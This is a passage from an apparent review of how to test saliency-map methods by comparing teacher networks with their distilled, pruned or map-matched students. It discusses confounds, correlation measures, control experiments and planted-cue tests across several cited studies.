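Researchers can also study model size without distillation. In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025) compared three Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which Meta had trained separately on the same text. After further training on two classification tasks, the smallest model was 89.0 per cent accurate at recognising paraphrases and the largest 92.3 per cent. They then used SHAP and LIME to find each model's most important words. LIME fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs on altered copies of one input, and uses the linear model's weights as scores. The models' top words generally overlapped little.

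Rai and colleagues conclude that the models base their predictions on different words. The difference in size may be part of the reason, but two networks of the same size can have quite different saliency maps when only the random seed differs. The researchers did not include a second model of the same size for comparison. They also computed the saliency scores from logits, which can differ between models with identical probabilities.

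*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) avoids comparing maps directly. It uses the LIME explanations of one model to predict the behaviour of another, with six Qwen language models answering high-school exam questions. These are the results for explanations of the largest model, with 32 billion parameters:

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 32 billion (itself) | 89.6% |
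| 14 billion | 80.8% |
| 7 billion | 80.0% |
| 3 billion | 69.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 62.7% |
| 0.5 billion | 54.3% |

The explanations became less useful as the gap in size grew. But as with Park's students, the smaller models probably also gave different answers more often, so the decline reflects differences in their answers as well as in their reasoning.

A small model can still be a good stand-in for a large one. *AttriBoT* (2024) removes one piece of a language model's context at a time and measures how much less likely the model's response becomes. Scores from a small model were highly correlated with those from a larger model of the same family, provided that both scored the larger model's response. This conflicts less with the Llama-2 result than it appears to, for two reasons. Two models that give the response similar probabilities with and without each piece must also have similar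 occlusion scores, and scores for pieces of context can correlate highly even when the ranking of individual words is unstable. The effect of model size on the comparison therefore depends on the saliency method and on what it scores.

### The distillation loss

An experimenter also has to decide how much the student learns from the teacher and how much from the true labels. Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024), in *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*, varied this balance while keeping the architectures fixed. Their teacher was a ResNet-50, and their student was a MobileNetV3 with about a tenth as many parameters. They trained five students at each of five settings, ranging from only the true labels to only the teacher's soft labels, and made saliency maps with Grad-CAM and three of its variants.

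Wilfling and colleagues tested the maps by deleting highly scored pixels and by comparing the maps with outlines of the objects. Students trained on true labels alone had the best maps on both tests, while those trained on a mixture of true and soft labels tended to have the worst. Students trained only on soft labels were the most accurate, so in this case higher accuracy did not mean better maps.

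The result for the mixtures is puzzling because the printed loss omits the factor $\tau^2$, which normally stops a high temperature from weakening the soft labels. The temperature was 50, so the soft labels' gradients would be about 2,500 times too small. If the code follows the formula, the students trained on both kinds of label learned almost entirely from the true labels, at least early in training, and should have resembled the undistilled students.

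Czufarow and Babin (2026) also varied the temperature in *Transferring Visual Explanations*. They distilled a ResNet-152 into a ResNet-34 and measured what share of each heatmap's total weight fell on the object. Guided Grad-CAM, in the last column, multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backprop to get finer detail.

| Temperature | Weight on teacher's outputs | Accuracy | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
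| No distillation | | 73.3% | 0.092 | 0.203 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 74.0% | 0.097 | 0.185 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 73.3% | 0.082 | 0.181 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 73.4% | 0.084 | 0.185 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 74.0% | 0.095 | 0.186 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 71.6% | 0.077 | 0.161 |

They conclude that the weight on the teacher matters far more than the temperature, and that a tenfold change in temperature had little effect. But the comparison they describe is between temperatures of 4 and 10, a 2.5-fold change. Raising the temperature from 1 to 10 lowered the Grad-CAM score by 0.013, while raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered it by only 0.005. Their conclusion is clearly right only for Guided Grad-CAM.

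The absolute scores are also oddly low. If an object fills a quarter of the image, a map with the same value everywhere would score 0.25, but these Grad-CAM maps scored less than 0.10. For Park's students, the map's peak fell on the object at least two-thirds of the time on photographs from the same collection.

Neither study compared the student's maps with the teacher's. A teacher's map of a dog may highlight the head and a student's the tail, and both would score well against an outline of the dog. The two studies are evidence that the loss affects a student's maps, which will usually change their correlation with the teacher's, but they don't show whether the correlation would rise or fall.

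Other terms in the loss can also have large effects. In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) trained LSTM text classifiers with an added penalty that pushes the internal vectors for different words apart. When the task was to classify questions by type, the average correlation between four saliency methods' maps of the same model rose from 0.52 to 0.98. Accuracy generally stayed about the same. These correlations are between methods, not between a teacher and a student, but they show how much the training loss can affect agreement between maps even when the saliency methods don't change.

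### Architecture families

Czufarow and Babin also paired three teachers with four students from different families. One teacher and one student were Vision Transformers, which divide a picture into patches and use attention, and the rest were convolutional networks. These are the Guided Grad-CAM scores for the three teachers and for the ResNet-34 that learned from each:

| Teacher | Teacher's score | ResNet-34 student's score |
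|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.339 | 0.185 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 0.045 | 0.187 |
| Vision Transformer (large) | 0.032 | 0.183 |

The teachers' scores differ by a factor of ten, but the students' scores are almost identical. Czufarow and Babin attribute this to the student's architecture, which they think limits what it can learn from any teacher. Another possible explanation is that all three ResNet-34 students stayed close to their common starting point, since each started from weights already trained on ImageNet and then had only 15 passes of distillation at a low learning rate.

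The small Vision Transformer distilled from the large one is the exception, matching its teacher almost exactly on all four map scores. Its Guided Grad-CAM score, for example, went from 0.069 before distillation to 0.032 after. Students may inherit much more from a teacher of the same family, but a match this close could also be an error in the evaluation. The paper also prints scores for the large Vision Transformer paired with the small EfficientNet-B0, but its text calls that result "anticipated", so it is best treated as a prediction.

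The baseline is also inconsistent. The undistilled ResNet-34 has a Grad-CAM score of 0.063 in the experiment with different families and 0.092 in the experiment with different losses, although its accuracy is the same in both. After distillation from ResNet-152, it scores about 0.083 in either experiment, which is about 32 per cent better than the first baseline and 10 per cent worse than the second.

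A student and teacher with similar architectures can produce similar saliency maps even if the student has not learned to imitate the teacher. Adebayo and colleagues examined a network that sums the outputs of a single convolutional layer and found that its saliency maps mostly capture edges. Two convolutional networks could therefore have similar maps partly because both are built to respond to edges, while a convolutional network and a Transformer would not have this reason for similarity. Ding and Koehn kept teacher and student in the same architecture family, which avoids a mismatch but may raise the correlations because of the shared architecture.

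### Inherited weights and embeddings

A student can start with some of its teacher's layers instead of random weights, as DistilBERT did. Sanh and colleagues found that starting from random weights lowered the GLUE score more than removing the loss term for matching BERT's output probabilities, which lowered it by 2.96 points. *How to Distill your BERT* (2023) always gave the student its teacher's embeddings and varied which other layers it received. On a task that involves judging whether a sentence answers a question, students that started from the teacher's lower layers did significantly better.

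Copied layers can make two maps similar even if the models use those layers' output differently, as with Zafar and colleagues' classifiers, which shared most of their lower layers. If the copied layers respond much more strongly to "companies" than to the other words, "companies" will probably get a large score in both models. Signed scores can sometimes reveal the difference, because with gradient times input the score could be positive in one model and negative in the other. Measures that ignore the sign, such as the vector norm, would miss this.

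This agreement is partly real, because the copied layers process the words in the same way, but it isn't evidence that learning to match outputs leads to matching reasoning.

Pruning is an extreme case of inheritance because it removes weights from the teacher instead of training a new network. Park and colleagues removed 97 per cent of VGG16's weights in 16 rounds and retrained the rest on the labelled photographs after each one. The pruned network had 0.53 million parameters, compared with roughly 4 million for their half-width student, but its maps were closer to the teacher's, with a similarity of 0.790 against 0.705. This was despite retraining that apparently didn't use the teacher's outputs. The pruned network was also more accurate, at 87.42 against 83.75, so inheritance may not account for the whole difference in similarity.

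It is unclear whether the students in the 2021 test inherited weights. Ding and Koehn followed DistilBERT's set-up for distillation and kept the teacher's width, so they could have copied its layers, but they don't mention starting weights in their paper. The training commands in the appendix include neither a teacher nor saved weights, so they can't be the full procedure for training the students. The *tarsius* code release from the account shuoyangd has instructions for computing the maps from finished models but does not cover distillation.

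If the students started from their teachers' layers, copying could explain some of the Transformer's SmoothGrad correlation of about 0.6. The low correlations for the LSTM and QRNN would then be more surprising, because those students kept most of their teachers' layers and would have started as near-copies.

### Scoring and comparing the maps

Some saliency methods multiply a gradient by the input, and the input is the same for both models. Take a white digit that covers a fifth of a black image, with pixel values of 1 and 0, and two networks whose gradients are unrelated random numbers from a bell curve. Every black pixel gets a score of zero from both networks. The signed scores have an average correlation of zero. If $p$ is the white share of the image, the correlation of their absolute values is

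$$r = \frac{\tfrac{2}{\pi}(1-p)}{1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}p} \approx 0.58 \quad \text{for } p = 0.2$$

So whether these two networks seem to agree depends entirely on whether one keeps the signs.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured this effect by computing Integrated Gradients with and without the factor $x_i - x'_i$ while randomising a network's weights. For an image network, similarity to the original map was almost twice as high with the factor. For a BERT model that classified film reviews, cosine similarity fell to near zero with or without it. They explain that each word's score sums over many embedding dimensions, and positive and negative terms tend to cancel. The layers they list as randomised do not include the embeddings, so sharing embeddings alone probably wouldn't give two language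 models similar maps. They recommend comparing maps with and without the factor.

The settings of a saliency method can also suit one model better than the other. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that randomised image networks were less smooth, which made the usual approximation to the integral in integrated gradients less accurate. A fixed number of steps, such as Ding and Koehn's 100, could therefore be enough for a student but too few for its teacher. For SmoothGrad, Ding and Koehn set the variance of the noise to 0.15 times the norm of the embedding matrix. If a student's embeddings were twice as long as its teacher's, the variance would double but the standard deviation would grow by only 41 per cent, so the student's noise would be about 30 per cent weaker relative to its embeddings.

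The choice of correlation can reverse a verdict. Jukić and colleagues give two invented maps for "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Both give "great" by far the highest score, and they put the other six words, with scores between 0.01 and 0.06, in exactly opposite orders. Pearson's correlation is 0.99. Kendall's rank correlation subtracts the share of word pairs in opposite order from the share in the same order, which gives

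$$\tau = \frac{6 - 15}{21} \approx -0.43$$

They prefer Pearson's correlation because small changes among unimportant words should not count for much, which is reasonable for this sentence. They also note that Pearson's values were consistently higher on real maps, but a higher value is not necessarily more accurate. The example could equally be a reason for caution about Pearson's correlation, which is nearly perfect here even though the maps agree about only one word.

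Input length matters as well. Suppose both maps give one word a score of 1 and all the others 0, and each score then gets independent noise with standard deviation $s$. For an input of $n$ words, the correlation is roughly

$$r \approx \frac{1}{1 + n s^2}$$

With $s = 0.1$, the correlation is 0.93 for a seven-word sentence and 0.25 for a 300-word passage, even though the maps match equally well on the word that matters. If 12 words in the passage shared the top score, the correlation would rise to about 0.8. This may be why SmoothGrad did so well on the Transformer with the long CoNLL passages, which often mention the same people many times. A difference in correlation between PTB and CoNLL is therefore hard to attribute to either the saliency method or the models.

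The content of the inputs also affects the comparison. When Park's team removed 90 per cent of the weights from a VGG16 trained on ImageNet, its maps had a similarity of 0.925 to the originals, compared with 0.790 in their main pruning experiment. They suspect the score was higher because most ImageNet pictures show one object in the centre. The two experiments also differed in how much they pruned, but a network whose maps always highlight the centre would score well on such a test set.

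## Controls that would make the comparison informative

Seven controls help to separate a poor saliency method from the other reasons why a student's map may differ from its teacher's:

| Control | Premise it checks | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only inputs on which both models give the same answer | The outputs match | How much of the difference between maps comes from different answers |
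| Compare outputs on masked inputs too | The outputs match | Whether the student is still a good copy on the altered inputs that some methods use |
| Train several students of one teacher | Nothing else moves the maps | Chance differences between training runs |
| Train an independent student of the same size | Matching outputs mean matching reasoning | What imitation adds to learning the task |
| Train a student of a different teacher | Matching outputs mean matching reasoning | What comes from this teacher and not from soft labels in general |
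| Use an untrained model | Nothing else moves the maps | Agreement due to the input, the architecture or the method |
| Vary one configuration factor at a time | Nothing else moves the maps | The separate effects of depth, width, starting weights and loss |

Stanton's team used students of a different teacher, and Mason-Williams's team used independent students, to measure copying in the models' answers. The same kinds of model can provide baselines for comparing saliency maps.

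Experimenters should compare all pairs of models on the same inputs, those on which the teacher and every trained student agree. Otherwise one pair may get easier inputs than another. The untrained model's answers are arbitrary, so experimenters should ignore them when choosing inputs and compute its saliency maps for the teacher's answer.

Checking masked inputs would distinguish the film-review classifier that relied on "dull" from the one that relied on "tedious". Researchers could also distil on masked reviews. The "dull" classifier's output drops to 0 when "dull" is masked but stays at 1 when "tedious" is masked, so its student would have to use "dull" to match it.

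Occlusion uses only a model's outputs on the full input and its masked versions. If teacher and student match on all of those outputs, their occlusion maps must match too, even if occlusion measures importance badly. Applied to occlusion, the model consistency test therefore mostly measures how well the student copies the teacher. It can reveal more about gradient methods, because models with close outputs can still have very different gradients.

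If one factor is varied at a time, the first student has the teacher's full architecture, the next has fewer layers, and so on until the usual student is reached. But factors can interact. Removing layers may do more damage in a narrow network, for example, so testing every combination is safer. Two settings each for depth, width and starting weights give eight kinds of student, and training each kind five times takes 40 runs. That is practical for small Transformers but not for large language models.

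None of the seven examines the premise that a faithful method gives similar maps to models that reason alike. Comparing the teacher with an exact rewrite of itself would test this premise without any training. For example, the rewrite could shift the embeddings and have the first layer undo the shift. The two versions reason identically, so any difference between their maps must come from the method and its settings.

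### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter runs one saliency method on five models and gets these average correlations. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Pair of models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two students of the same teacher | 0.75 |
| Teacher and student | 0.60 |
| Teacher and independent student | 0.50 |
| Teacher and untrained model | 0.40 |

The correlation of 0.60 between the student's and teacher's maps is less impressive than it looks on its own, because the teacher's maps already have a correlation of 0.40 with those of a model that has learned nothing. Learning the task raises this by 0.10, and imitating the teacher raises it by another 0.10. These differences show that imitation had a visible but small effect on the maps. They do not measure shares of the teacher's reasoning, because correlations don't add up in that way.

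The two students share an architecture, a loss and a teacher, but their maps correlate at only 0.75. The shortfall of 0.25 comes from randomness in training or in the saliency method, as SmoothGrad and SHAP both use random sampling. Running the method twice on the same student would show how much of the shortfall comes from the method.

The remaining gap of 0.15, between 0.75 and 0.60, reflects a systematic difference between the teacher and its students. The method may describe one size of network better than another, or the students may reason differently from the teacher. Only this gap could count against the method, but the four correlations can't show which explanation is right.

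Averaging the maps of several students removes some of the chance variation. If each student's map consists of a part common to all students plus independent noise, the average of $k$ students' maps has a correlation with the teacher's of

$$r_k = \frac{r_{ts}}{\sqrt{r_{ss} + (1-r_{ss})/k}}$$

where $r_{ts}$ is the teacher–student correlation and $r_{ss}$ the student–student one. Three students would raise 0.60 to 0.66, and no number of students could raise it above 0.69.

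Changing a single number can reverse the verdict:

| Change | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Student–student falls to 0.60 | The teacher is as close to each student as the students are to one another, so there is no systematic gap to blame on the method |
| Teacher–student rises to 0.75 | The gap disappears here too, though a method that misses real differences could also cause this |
| Independent student rises to 0.60 | Imitation has no visible effect, so the comparison can't support any claim based on copying |
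| Untrained model rises to 0.50 | Learning the task adds nothing, and most of the agreement comes from the input, the architecture or the method |
| Untrained model falls to 0 | The maps depend heavily on what the models learned, so 0.60 is much better evidence of shared reasoning |

Training another student on a different teacher would separate the effect of copying this teacher from the effect of learning from any teacher. If that student's maps had a correlation of 0.57 with the first teacher's, 0.07 of the 0.10 from imitation would come from learning from any teacher and only 0.03 from copying this one.

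Detecting a difference in correlation as small as 0.10 requires several training runs for each kind of student. Suppose correlations vary between students of the same kind with a standard deviation of 0.04. With one distilled and one independent student, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.057, so a difference of 0.10 could easily be due to chance. With five of each, the standard error of the difference between their means falls to 0.025, and 0.10 is four standard errors.

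### Students trained to match the maps

A tempting repair is to make the student reason like its teacher by training it on the teacher's saliency maps as well as its outputs. Park's team did this with Grad-CAM, and Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, developed the idea into a general method. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} + \lambda\,\big[1 - \cos\big(M^t(x),\, M^s(x)\big)\big]$$

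where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$ is the usual distillation loss and $M^t$ and $M^s$ are the two models' maps for the class the teacher predicted. They used Grad-CAM for ordinary networks. They also tested B-cos networks, whose design provides a set of weights for each input that can serve as its explanation.

Matching the maps helped most when data were scarce. With 50 ImageNet photographs per class, it raised a ResNet-18 student's agreement with its ResNet-34 teacher from 55.5 to 61.7 per cent. With the full training set, it raised agreement only from 81.2 to 81.6 per cent.

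Another experiment used pictures of land birds and water birds. In training, every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water. The teacher had learned from earlier training to rely on the bird, and was right on 61.2 per cent of mixed images, such as a land bird on water. Students built from four other kinds of network and trained by ordinary distillation were right on only 20.5 to 27.5 per cent. Every wrong answer on a mixed image matches the background, so the students' answers matched the background on at least 72 per cent of these images.

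The students and the teacher both did well on ordinary images, but the students' maps often highlighted the background where the teacher's highlighted the bird. Under the model consistency test, this difference would have counted against the saliency method, even though the mixed images show that the models did rely on different things. Keeping only the predictions on which the models agreed would not have helped, because they agreed on most ordinary images. With map matching, the students' accuracy on the mixed images rose by 10 to 14 percentage points and their agreement with the teacher by 9 to 12.

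Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also ran what amounts to a different-teacher control for maps. They used two B-cos teachers that did the same task about equally well, but whose maps overlapped to different degrees with the boxes drawn around objects. These are the overlap scores out of 100:

| | First teacher | Second teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 21.3 | 49.7 | 28.4 |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 31.6 | 35.7 | 4.1 |
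| Student, map matching | 24.8 | 45.7 | 20.9 |

Ordinary distillation passed on about 14 per cent of the difference between the teachers' maps, and map matching about 74 per cent.

A student trained to match a method's maps can't be used to test that method, because the training loss already rewards the agreement that the test measures. High agreement shows that training worked, and training could work even for a useless method. For example, if the method computes its maps from logits, the student can change its maps without changing any of its probabilities.

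To save computation, the researchers calculated some teachers' maps once, then cropped and flipped them together with the images. These stored maps move exactly with the picture, while the teacher's real maps change slightly when the picture shifts by a few pixels. A Vision Transformer trained on the stored maps produced maps that moved almost exactly with the picture, so in this respect it matched its training target rather than its teacher's behaviour.

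The better answers on mixed images are more informative, because the loss did not include those images. They suggest that the teacher's maps contained useful information about which features to use. But hand-drawn outlines of the birds might have helped too, so the improvement doesn't prove that the maps were faithful to the teacher.

Map matching has since spread to other tasks. *XD-RCDepth* (2025) trains a small network to estimate distances from camera and radar data, and matches the student's Grad-CAM-style maps to the teacher's at several layers. Anyone testing a saliency method on an existing student should therefore check what the student's training loss included.

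### Students trained to match internal features

Another option is to match the values inside the networks and leave the maps out of the loss. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, do this with a method called SubDistill. It is for cases where the student needs only a few of the teacher's classes, such as types of wading bird. At each of up to four layers, it minimises

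$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert V(a_s - \mu_s) - U^\top (a_t - \mu_t)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the student's and teacher's internal values, and $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ are their averages. $U$ selects a limited number of directions in the teacher's values. $V$ can only rotate or reflect the student's values, so the student itself has to learn the right features. Chormai and colleagues prove that when the loss is zero, the student's values have the same geometry as the selected part of the teacher's.

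A small convolutional network designed for mobile phones, distilled from a big one, reached 76.7 per cent accuracy on types of truck with output matching alone and 89.1 per cent with SubDistill. The teacher's accuracy was 93.6 per cent.

One experiment compared saliency maps from a ResNet-18 teacher with maps from much narrower students that had the same layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation maps from SubDistill students correlated better with the teacher's than maps from students trained on outputs alone, especially with little training data. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values ranked the students in the same order. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) used occlusion, which removes one patch of the image at a time. It found that maps from SubDistill and another feature-matching method tended to resemble the teacher's more than maps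 from students trained on outputs alone.

Feature matching partly avoids the circularity of map matching, because the loss contains no saliency maps of the student. The Shapley and occlusion results are the most useful here, since those methods use neither gradients nor internal values. But the SubDistill students were also more accurate than the output-only students. On wading birds, the difference was 2.8 percentage points with 80 per cent of the data and 6.2 points with 25 per cent. The gap in map agreement also widened with less data, so some of it may exist because the SubDistill students were better copies of the teacher overall.

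The comparison is more circular for gradient methods. SubDistill chooses the directions in $U$ partly by the gradient of the teacher's log-odds between its top two classes, so the student learns to match the features that are important according to gradients. But choosing directions this way adds little accuracy. On trucks, students reached 88.9 per cent when directions were chosen by how much the teacher's values vary along them, without gradients, and 86.3 per cent with random directions. Students trained with random directions would be fairer for testing gradient methods.

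Grad-CAM has a more serious problem because it reads the last convolutional layer directly. Suppose the features there match perfectly and both models compute their score from the matched features in the same way. If $\bar g$ is the average gradient with respect to those features, Grad-CAM's sum at each cell, before it sets negative totals to zero, is

$$\bar g^\top U^\top a_t \ \text{ for the teacher}, \qquad \bar g^\top V a_s \ \text{ for the student}$$

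These differ only by a constant shared by every cell, so the two maps are nearly identical by construction. Good agreement would again be weak evidence for Grad-CAM.

### Giving the explanations to the student

Another approach is to judge a saliency method by how much its maps help a student imitate the teacher, without assuming that the student reaches its answers in the same way. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Explanations*, trained students to predict how a BERT teacher would classify film reviews. The training data also marked the 10 per cent of words that a saliency method had scored highest. The students then predicted the teacher's answers for new reviews without these marks.

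Withholding the explanations at the end matters because a saliency map can give away the teacher's answer. One of the researchers' controls highlighted the first tenth of the review if the teacher's answer was positive and the second tenth if it was negative. Anyone could read the answer from these highlights without learning how the teacher reached it.

Some students learned to direct their attention to the highlighted words, and others learned to predict the highlights as a second task. The table has one student of each kind, a BERT model trained on 1,000 reviews and an LSTM trained on 4,000. It gives the percentage of new reviews on which each agreed with the teacher.

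| Words highlighted in training | BERT student (attention) | LSTM student (second task) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 71.1 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 75.8 |
| First or second tenth, by answer | 82.8 | 77.4 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 77.1 |
| Gradient norm | 91.6 | 77.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6 | 78.8 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 78.1 |

Across all the students, Pruthi and colleagues found that attention and Integrated Gradients were the most effective methods, and that the vanilla gradient and LIME were the least effective. The rankings of the methods agreed moderately well between students, with an average rank correlation of 0.52 across all combinations of student and training method.

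Attention maps raised the LSTM student's agreement with the teacher by 7 points, but random highlights raised it by 4.7 and highlights that merely encoded the answer raised it by 6.3. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on what the maps contained. The benefit for the BERT student is more convincing, because both controls made that student worse.

The test measures whether a saliency map gives the student usable hints, which is not quite the same as whether the map is faithful to the teacher. The teacher classified 93.5 per cent of reviews correctly, so highlighting words that people associate with praise or blame could help a student predict its answers even if the teacher used other words. Measuring agreement separately on the teacher's mistakes would help distinguish faithful maps from merely useful ones. A small study with people raised the share of mistakes to half of the reviews.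 Participants predicted the teacher's answers correctly 69 per cent of the time after seeing attention highlights and 75 per cent after seeing random ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, extended the approach to translation into English from German, French and Arabic. They fed the teacher's maps directly into the student's attention, during training and again at test time. In one experiment, the student had to reproduce the teacher's own translations. The score is BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. Without maps, the German student scored 54.6. These are its scores when the maps multiplied its attention scores:

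| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Attention | 75.4 |
| Value Zeroing | 74.2 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 70.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.3 |
| Vanilla gradient | 66.6 |
| GradientSHAP | 59.7 |

Value Zeroing removes one word's contribution through attention and measures how much another word's internal representation changes. Layer gradient × activation applies gradient times input to a hidden layer, and GradientSHAP estimates SHAP scores from gradients. Attention and Value Zeroing also ranked highest for French and Arabic, and GradientSHAP ranked last.

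Gains of 20 points are hard to interpret because each map depends on the translation the student is supposed to produce. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this and use the scores only to compare methods. When human translations were the target, random maps and maps that followed word order lowered BLEU slightly, so the student does need meaningful maps. But neither control contains information about the target. A better control would encode the target words without describing the teacher's reasoning, like the first-or-second-tenth highlights for film reviews.

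They also trained a separate Transformer to reconstruct each method's maps from a sentence and its translation. The better it could reconstruct a method's top three words, the more that method tended to help the student, with correlations of about 0.88 to 0.97. The student test may therefore favour maps that look like a Transformer's own attention, which would help explain why attention does so well.

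### Planted cues

None of these comparisons shows which saliency map is correct, but researchers can create a case in which they know much of the correct map. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) altered the training data of text classifiers by adding artificial words that give away the label. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains, researchers then verify that the model uses these words and check whether a saliency method ranks them near the top. Some popular configurations of saliency methods did badly even on simple planted cues. A method that others had considered too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT.

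Planted cues could resolve the ambiguity in the teacher–student comparison. Suppose the made-up word "zorb" appears in every negative film review in a teacher's training data and in no positive one. One student learns from the teacher on similar reviews, and another only on reviews without "zorb". The experimenter then adds "zorb" to positive reviews and counts how often each model changes its answer.

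| | Changes its answer | Correct score for "zorb" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 95% | High |
| Student trained with "zorb" | 90% | High |
| Student trained without it | 2% | Near zero |

A faithful method should give the cue "zorb" a high score for the teacher and the first student, but not for the second. A method that gives all three models the same map misses a real difference, although it would score well on the ordinary model consistency test. The experimenter has to measure each student's reliance on the cue directly, because students can pick up some of their teacher's behavior from ordinary examples.

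The test inputs also need to separate the planted cue from other evidence. If a review is scathing and also contains the planted word "zorb", the model may have used either to classify it. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), which tests classifiers that read both images and text, keeps only inputs on which the model follows the planted cue even though the other evidence points to a different label.

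Experimenters can also vary how much a student relies on a cue. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added a coloured block, with one colour per class, to between 0 and 100 per cent of the training images in steps of 10 per cent, and trained a separate classifier at each level. The more a classifier depended on the block, the less importance a good saliency method should have given to the real content of the images. Students trained this way would provide a similar scale for the teacher–student comparison, because a faithful method's maps for the two models should differ more as their reliance on the cue differs more.

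*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses synthetic pictures of filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds. Its networks were about 99 per cent accurate, so the paper assumes that the correct saliency map covers the shape. That accuracy shows that the networks used the shape, but not that they used all of it, since one corner can be enough to tell a square from a circle. This problem is less likely when the cue is a single word planted in a text.

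Finding a cue that is present may also be easier than noticing that one is missing. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on internal features of GPT-2 Small, using pairs of sentences with a known difference in sentiment. Saliency scored 0.792 at identifying inserted sentiment but only 0.520 at identifying deleted sentiment, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method could therefore correctly highlight "zorb" in the teacher and still fail to show that the second student ignores it, so the comparison needs both students.
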